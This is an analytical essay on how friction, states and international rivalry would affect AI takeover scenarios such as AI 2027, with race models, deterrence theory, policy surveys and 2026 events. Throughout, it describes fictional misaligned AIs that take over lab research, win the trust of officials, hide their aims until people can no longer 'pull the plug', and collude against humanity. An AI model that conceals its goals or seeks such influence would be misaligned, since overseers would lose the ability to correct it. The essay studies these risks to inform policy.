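In AI 2027, Agent-5 needs far fewer users to gain political influence than to transform the economy. By the end of 2027, it is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, who talk to it for hours a day. A few hundred powerful people could adopt an excellent adviser in weeks, even if their departments took years to approve it. Slow adoption across the economy therefore offers little protection against an AI that gains influence over the people in charge.

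### Whether research depends on the outside world

The forecasters also reply that a laboratory doesn't have to wait for everyone else. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separates two bottlenecks. One is a limit on AI research, mainly from a shortage of compute, and the other is a limit on how fast AI can change the economy, because of regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If both hold, progress takes decades, as AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, and the proceeds fund further improvement. If better algorithms can overcome the limit on research, superintelligence could arrive while most of the economy still looked normal.

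Recent evidence supports part of this reply. METR found that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace of progress after October 2025. In February 2026, however, more than 80% of surveyed firms still reported no effect from AI. A laboratory has unusually little friction because its staff understand the tools, can change their own procedures and can usually undo a mistake. IFP, a policy research group in Washington, also finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says less is known about how much this would speed up improvements in AI's abilities.

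But research still depends on outside money. The Inference reviewer notes that companies in *AI 2027* devote 80% or more of their compute to research in 2027, which they can afford only because they expect enormous sales. In the scenario, the leading company's annual revenue reaches about $120 billion by mid-2027. By comparison, Microsoft earned slightly under $50 billion in 2024 from the business version of Office 365, one of the most widely used products in the world. The revenue forecast relies on an outside analysis in which customers pay for hundreds of thousands of AI workers, including 90,000 researchers at $20,000 a month. Those researchers alone would bring in about $22 billion a year.

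If customers adopt AI more slowly, revenue will be lower, companies will buy fewer chips, and research will slow down. If a company plans to quadruple its compute each year for two years but only doubles it each year, it ends up with a quarter of the compute it planned. Under Greenblatt's formula, its software research then runs at a little over half the planned speed.

Slow adoption has a limited effect on AI development, because investors can pay for chips years before customers do. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was also slightly above the scenario's figure. A takeoff that lasted less than a year would run mainly on chips already installed. Slow adoption could therefore postpone the start of a takeoff, perhaps by years, but would do little to stop one that had begun.

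Laboratories can also slow their own work. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and China's defences against them slow DeepCent by about 25%, and later by 40%. OpenBrain's security measures slow it too, though by less. Safety testing could have a similar effect if a company were willing to wait for the results.

### What friction would delay

The next table gives rough judgements of how much friction would delay the main events of *AI 2027* if the AI were as capable as it is in the story.

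| Event in *AI 2027* | Where friction occurs | Probable delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over OpenBrain's research, 2027 | Laboratory | Weeks or months |
| The committee votes on Agent-4, October 2027 | Government | Months, while Agent-4 keeps working |
| Senior officials rely on Agent-5, December 2027 | Government | Weeks or months for a few leaders, years for whole departments |
| AI does a quarter of remote jobs, October 2027 | Economy | Several years |
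| Factories make a million robots a month, 2028 | Construction and government | One to several years |

Bureaucratic friction would therefore do little to prevent the most dangerous part of the scenario, in which a misaligned AI takes over a laboratory's research and designs its successor. Friction could even make this more likely, because the committee would need time and agreement to shut Agent-4 down, while OpenBrain could keep using it by doing nothing.

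Delays would affect the later events more. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". The AIs kill almost everyone only after robots have filled the zones and spread beyond them. If the robots took ten years to build instead of two, the AIs would depend on human workers for eight more years and would have to hide their aims throughout. Researchers would have more time to find evidence against them, but would be using AI tools those AIs had helped build.

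## The role of states: rivals in a race, regulators and owners

In AI-safety scenarios, presidents sign contracts with AI companies, spies steal models and military forces move around Taiwan. But the scenarios mostly reduce a state to its leader and its security agencies, and they show only two states in any detail. Parliaments, courts, voters and smaller countries rarely change what happens.

### Government projects and emergency powers

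Leopold Aschenbrenner gave government the largest role. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He found it absurd that officials would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. The government might work with AI companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and wouldn't necessarily have to nationalise them. In this scenario, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and Congress would help pay for chips and power.

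One of Aschenbrenner's main reasons was security, since he thought no company could protect its models from Chinese intelligence on its own. He also thought that safety depended on the size of the American lead. A two-year lead would let the project slow down to solve alignment problems at the most dangerous moment, while a two-month lead would force it to keep going.

In *AI 2027*, the government takes control more gradually. The Pentagon quietly begins contracting with OpenBrain in 2026. After China steals Agent-2, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. Some officials suggest nationalising OpenBrain, but others fear that this would ruin a successful company, and the president settles for stricter security. In the slowdown ending, he closes the AGI projects of OpenBrain's rivals under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry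 for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, and the government supervises the company but does not own it.

### Allies, legislatures, courts and elections

America's allies learn very little in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British don't know about its best systems. Foreign leaders demand a pause in October 2027, but this doesn't affect the vote over Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, courts hardly appear, and the 2028 presidential election comes after the most important decisions.

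These gaps follow partly from the story's speed. A lawsuit or a new law could easily take longer than the nine months between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence. If events ran five times slower, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider plausible, those nine months would become nearly four years, long enough for at least one national election and several appeals. Smaller countries would also have time to use their influence over the chip supply. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

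Officials in smaller countries have begun to rehearse their own AI crises. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a day-long exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in 2025. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played the cabinet of a country that had funded FlowGPT, a leading AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

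Acting against the developer would have meant the officials admitting their own mistake and damaging a company they had backed as a national asset, a problem that hardly arises in *AI 2027*. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's account of how dangerous it was. Then a rival released a similar model that anyone could download, and the officials lost even their influence over the developer. A state that part-owns or funds an AI company may therefore be a weaker regulator of it.

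### Whether other people can defend themselves

Kokotajlo and colleagues also leave most defence to the leading American and Chinese AIs. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet their scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings.

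Buterin applies this to the biological attack that ends the race story. He suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold, and better immunity 1.5-fold. Together these would cut it 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in an unprotected population. With these defences the number would fall to about 0.8, so the outbreak would die out.

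He argues that a good chance of partial failure might be enough to deter an AI in an already comfortable position from attacking, though he doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. He makes similar arguments about hacking, where defenders could use AI to find bugs before releasing their software, and about persuasion, where people could have their own AIs warn them of manipulation. He therefore favors spreading AI widely enough to maintain a balance of power. He thinks that helping one well-meaning company or country get far ahead may make everyone less safe.

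Buterin's objection is strong against the assumption that only the leader improves, but weaker against the plot of *AI 2027*, because by 2030 its AIs have the trust of both governments and control most of the robots. Buterin says his defences require local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control. They also require at least one capable AI that is loyal to the people it defends, whereas in the race ending the American and Chinese AIs cooperate against humanity. His argument is therefore mainly a reason to prevent that concentration of control, and slower progress would leave more time to do so.

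### A mathematical model of the race

The committee members who vote to keep using Agent-4 fear losing to China more than they fear the AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how such fears could lead every competitor to take risks they would all rather avoid.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If μ is large, a team's capability affects its chance of winning much more than skipping precautions does.

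A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins have become riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

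s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, and when they know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
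| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity always increases the risk of disaster, and extra teams usually do. The surprising result is that knowledge increases it too. Teams that know nothing about their position all choose the same moderate risk, but a team that knows it is weak will gamble to catch up. (When skill matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.)

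When every team has full information, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. That team takes only as much risk as it needs to stay ahead. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for a long lead, and explains why a two-month gap is so dangerous in *AI 2027*. A government can also make the race safer by reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

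The percentages depend on the chosen numbers and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions always slow developers down, although companies may need some of them to make a product that works. The model is useful because it shows that a race can be dangerous even if no one is reckless or misinformed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that is losing a race can also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

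*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens other states because the rival may lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate them. Other states therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

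The sabotage could escalate. A state might begin by spying on a company's messages, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would make it harder to bomb, but construction would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

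Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a crash programme like Aschenbrenner's. They say that satellites would easily spot a huge data centre in the American desert, that China would not wait for the programme to succeed, and that security rules would exclude many Chinese citizens who do research at American companies. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the dangerous abilities it would ban and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. They would prefer rivals to agree on which actions would provoke sabotage, leave their data centres vulnerable, build them far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake.

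Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. American companies have nevertheless automated more and more of their research in public, which suggests that they don't expect sabotage yet. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts the strongest reaction when AI does all the research by itself.

A more serious difficulty is that a rival might not notice in time. Suppose China has a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous American project early enough and, if it does, a 70% chance of stopping it. The project then has a 58% chance of surviving, and an American president might accept those odds. Detection would be particularly hard if the takeoff ran on existing data centres. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by up to 40% without ending its programme. Sabotage on that scale would change the size of a lead but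 would not deter anyone from racing.

### What it means to treat a state as one player

Both theories simplify the analysis by treating each competitor as a unitary actor with one set of aims. Armstrong and colleagues can calculate a team's best choice from a few numbers, and Hendrycks and colleagues can ask how a state would respond to a threat to its survival without knowing who is in office.

The race model's risk estimate depends on who counts as a team. At full enmity, when nobody knows any capabilities, the model gives a 50% risk if the teams are the United States and China, and 80% if they are five companies. Enmity is also hard to assign, because an executive may mainly want to beat another American company, a general may mainly fear China, and a safety researcher may not care who wins.

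Deterrence has a similar problem, because China can't deter the American president from starting a project that a company has started without telling him. An intelligence agency that has broken into a laboratory may also prefer to keep listening, because sabotage would reveal its presence. Allison's bargaining model predicts such conflicts, and any of them could weaken a threat that seems convincing in theory.

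### What defence scholars disagree about

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) questions what states would be racing for. The essays in this collection, from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, differ on whether speed makes war more likely.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because governments may misjudge one another. A faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger, since companies are already cutting corners to stay ahead. The race model supports Brundage's point about cutting corners and gives a reason to doubt that openness alone would help. But it omits the risk Kreps worries about, that a government starts a war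 over a false rumour.

James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another. To do that safely, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block every missile. It could never test such a plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves.

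If Fearon is right, losing the race would be less disastrous than the committee in *AI 2027* believes. In the race model this corresponds to lower enmity, and halving enmity between two fully informed teams reduces the risk from 67% to 42%. His argument is less reassuring about a misaligned AI that already advises both governments, because such an AI would not need to defeat their missiles.

Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack first. He considers three ways to prevent such an attack: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and offering something better in exchange for restraint. Retaliation is difficult when nobody can prove who carried out a cyberattack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the defensive approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing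 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's AI weapons, whoever reaches AGI first.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a form of arms control that could work for AI. Inspectors can recognise a missile silo, but military and civilian AI often run on the same chips and software, so checking one would expose secrets about the other. Under their proposal, a cartel of leading states and companies would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The cartel might help limit AI weapons, but it wouldn't address Agent-4, which is dangerous while still doing civilian research.

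### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has also watched officials and experts make these choices in its "Day After AGI" exercises. In each exercise, which lasts about two hours, participants play senior officials who learn of a crisis and recommend a response to the president. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in its first year, which implies an average of about 13 players per run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

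*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government help. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about humanity's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. The most aggressive responses would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

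*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of another exercise, in which AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants of an exercise in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic. Players again disagreed about basic judgements, such as whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them.

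These exercises are evidence against assuming that a state's level of hostility is fixed, because people with the same briefing and the same job chose opposite policies. They are much weaker evidence about what a real government would do, because the designers chose the crises and players in a two-hour game don't have to get a budget through Congress or win an election.

### A survey of national security practitioners

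Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked people who work in national security what they expect from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

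| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will AI reach human level in all domains? | Median 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents gave at least 10% |
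| Will AI make escalation between the US and China more likely? | 54% said yes, 7% said it would reduce the risk |
| Should the US seek arms control agreements on AI weapons? | 61% said yes, 10% said no |
| Must people make any decision to use nuclear weapons? | 96% said yes |

The respondents' answers on timing are close to those of the scenario writers, but their estimates of danger differ. The typical respondent gave a one-in-three chance that AI would escape human control, yet most thought a catastrophe on the scale described was less than 10% likely, and a majority put extinction below 1%. Many must therefore imagine a loss of control that is limited or reversible. Asked to choose the three greatest threats to the country, 72% included hostile people misusing AI, and 39% included humans gradually handing over decisions to it.

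Respondents also saw government as the main weakness. The most common complaint about American defences, made by 59%, was slow response to AI threats. Respondents wrote that officials lacked the expertise to check companies' claims and had no procedure for acting on a warning that AI was escaping control. But some rejected the idea of AGI as a guide to policy and accused companies of using it to attract investment.

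The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional networks, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against building superintelligence, supported the survey. The headline finding, that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept, comes from only the 56 people who answered both questions. But the survey closed before the public learned of several AI models that had broken into real systems that summer, so a later survey might well find more concern.

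### What governments did in 2026

Some events of 2026 resemble a race scenario. In January, the Pentagon declared in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to adopt the best models faster. The government also began a confidential review process for frontier models, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the rules for that process.

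The government's treatment of Anthropic is harder to fit into such a story. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues trace the dispute to contract talks that broke down early in the year. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

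The courts disagreed about whether it could do so. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

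The idea of an AI race between states can partly explain why a government would shut a leading developer out of defence work over contract terms. A government that sees AI as a decisive weapon will not want a private company to limit how it fights, and Aschenbrenner would have recognised the appeal court's concern about who controls the models. But he expected the government to draw the leading companies into a common effort, and a state that cared only about beating China would be unlikely to exclude one of its best developers over such a dispute.

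Four days after the appeal ruling, Anthropic's chief executive joined other industry leaders at the White House for the signing of a new accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies volunteered to adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

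The accord now has deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the six companies have until 31 December to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Even if the companies meet the first deadline, it will remain unclear whether an auditor could stop them from using a dangerous model.

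State governments have gone further by passing laws. New York and California have set rules for the largest developers (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). From January 2027, New York will require those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California has required published plans since January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report incidents and protects whistleblowers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

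Members of Congress also proposed bills to write limits like Anthropic's into law. In July, a Senate committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

| Event in 2026 | Would a race story have predicted it? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon adopts frontier models faster | Yes |
| Officials examine models before release | Yes, at least for security |
| The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | It would predict a struggle for control, but not the exclusion of a leading developer |
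| Federal courts disagree about the designations | No |
| Companies promise audits but remain free to press ahead | Partly, since a racing government would avoid strict rules |
| States require safety plans and incident reports | No |

Ordinary American politics explains the whole list better than a race story does, because agencies, courts, companies and states regularly pursue different aims. The race story could still be right about 2027. None of these laws or rulings has yet required a leading company to stop developing a model, and *AI 2027* also has courts and state governments in the background. It would be a better test if a regulator or judge tried to delay a model that the White House considered essential.

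### Plan A: an agreement between the United States and China

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, two governments make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Under the deal, all AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the other's companies are doing and inspectors can enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so none of them can gain control through a secret advance. The countries also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI hardware. Companies then improve their models slowly.

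Plan A resembles MAIM but adds a treaty and a planned route to superintelligence. It also answers Hendrycks and colleagues' objection that a moratorium would be ineffective without force behind it. According to the race model, having more teams that know more about one another should increase the risk. Plan A avoids this only if inspectors can enforce a minimum level of safety. If every team had to keep its safety level, s, at 0.9 or above, the risk would be at most 10% however many teams there were. The plan therefore depends on verification, much of which requires technology that nobody has yet built.

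Larsen and his co-authors call Plan A a recommendation. They don't expect governments to carry it out, but they offer the later events as predictions of what would happen if governments did. Showing that the deal is unlikely therefore doesn't refute the plan, though critics can still object that the deal is so unlikely that working towards it would waste effort, or that it wouldn't have the predicted effects.

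A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the deal would require political leaders to accept by about 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that it is inseparable from relations with China. The reader thought most politicians saw these as two unrelated issues, and noted that the United States had recently been busy with Iran, Venezuela and Greenland. American policy gives some support to this view. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that the American delegation rejected global governance of AI in favour of national sovereignty.

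The plan's defenders can reply that politicians don't need to accept a theory of superintelligence if they fear voters enough. In the scenario, presidential candidates face constant questions about AI and respond with increasingly dramatic proposals. An agreement also has some support already. Most of the practitioners in the security survey favoured arms control for AI weapons, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international tools for pacing automated AI research. But neither group endorsed a ten-year delay, and only 44% of the practitioners had confidence in international coordination as a safeguard.

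The same reader asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies, since it could use the Defense Production Act and angry voters might prefer nationalisation to a complicated treaty. The reader also doubted that a government could believe superintelligence was dangerous enough to require a deal with China and still leave it in private hands.

The best reply is that ownership and verification are separate problems. Chinese inspectors would need to know what an American data centre was running whether a company or the Pentagon owned it. Nationalisation might make a promise easier to keep, since the president could give orders directly, but it would make cheating easier too, because the same government would control both the research and the reports about it. It would also put the most powerful AIs under one authority, which is one of the outcomes Plan A aims to prevent. These are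 reasons for a government to choose Plan A over nationalisation, though they don't show that it would.

Timing may be a bigger problem than either objection. When the AI Futures Project published the plan, a deal in 2029 would have come a year before superintelligence. By November, its forecasters expected an AI better than any human researcher in 2027. They had already said they wanted something like Plan A soon because they didn't know how much time was left. But an earlier deal would have to rely on whatever verification methods existed by then.
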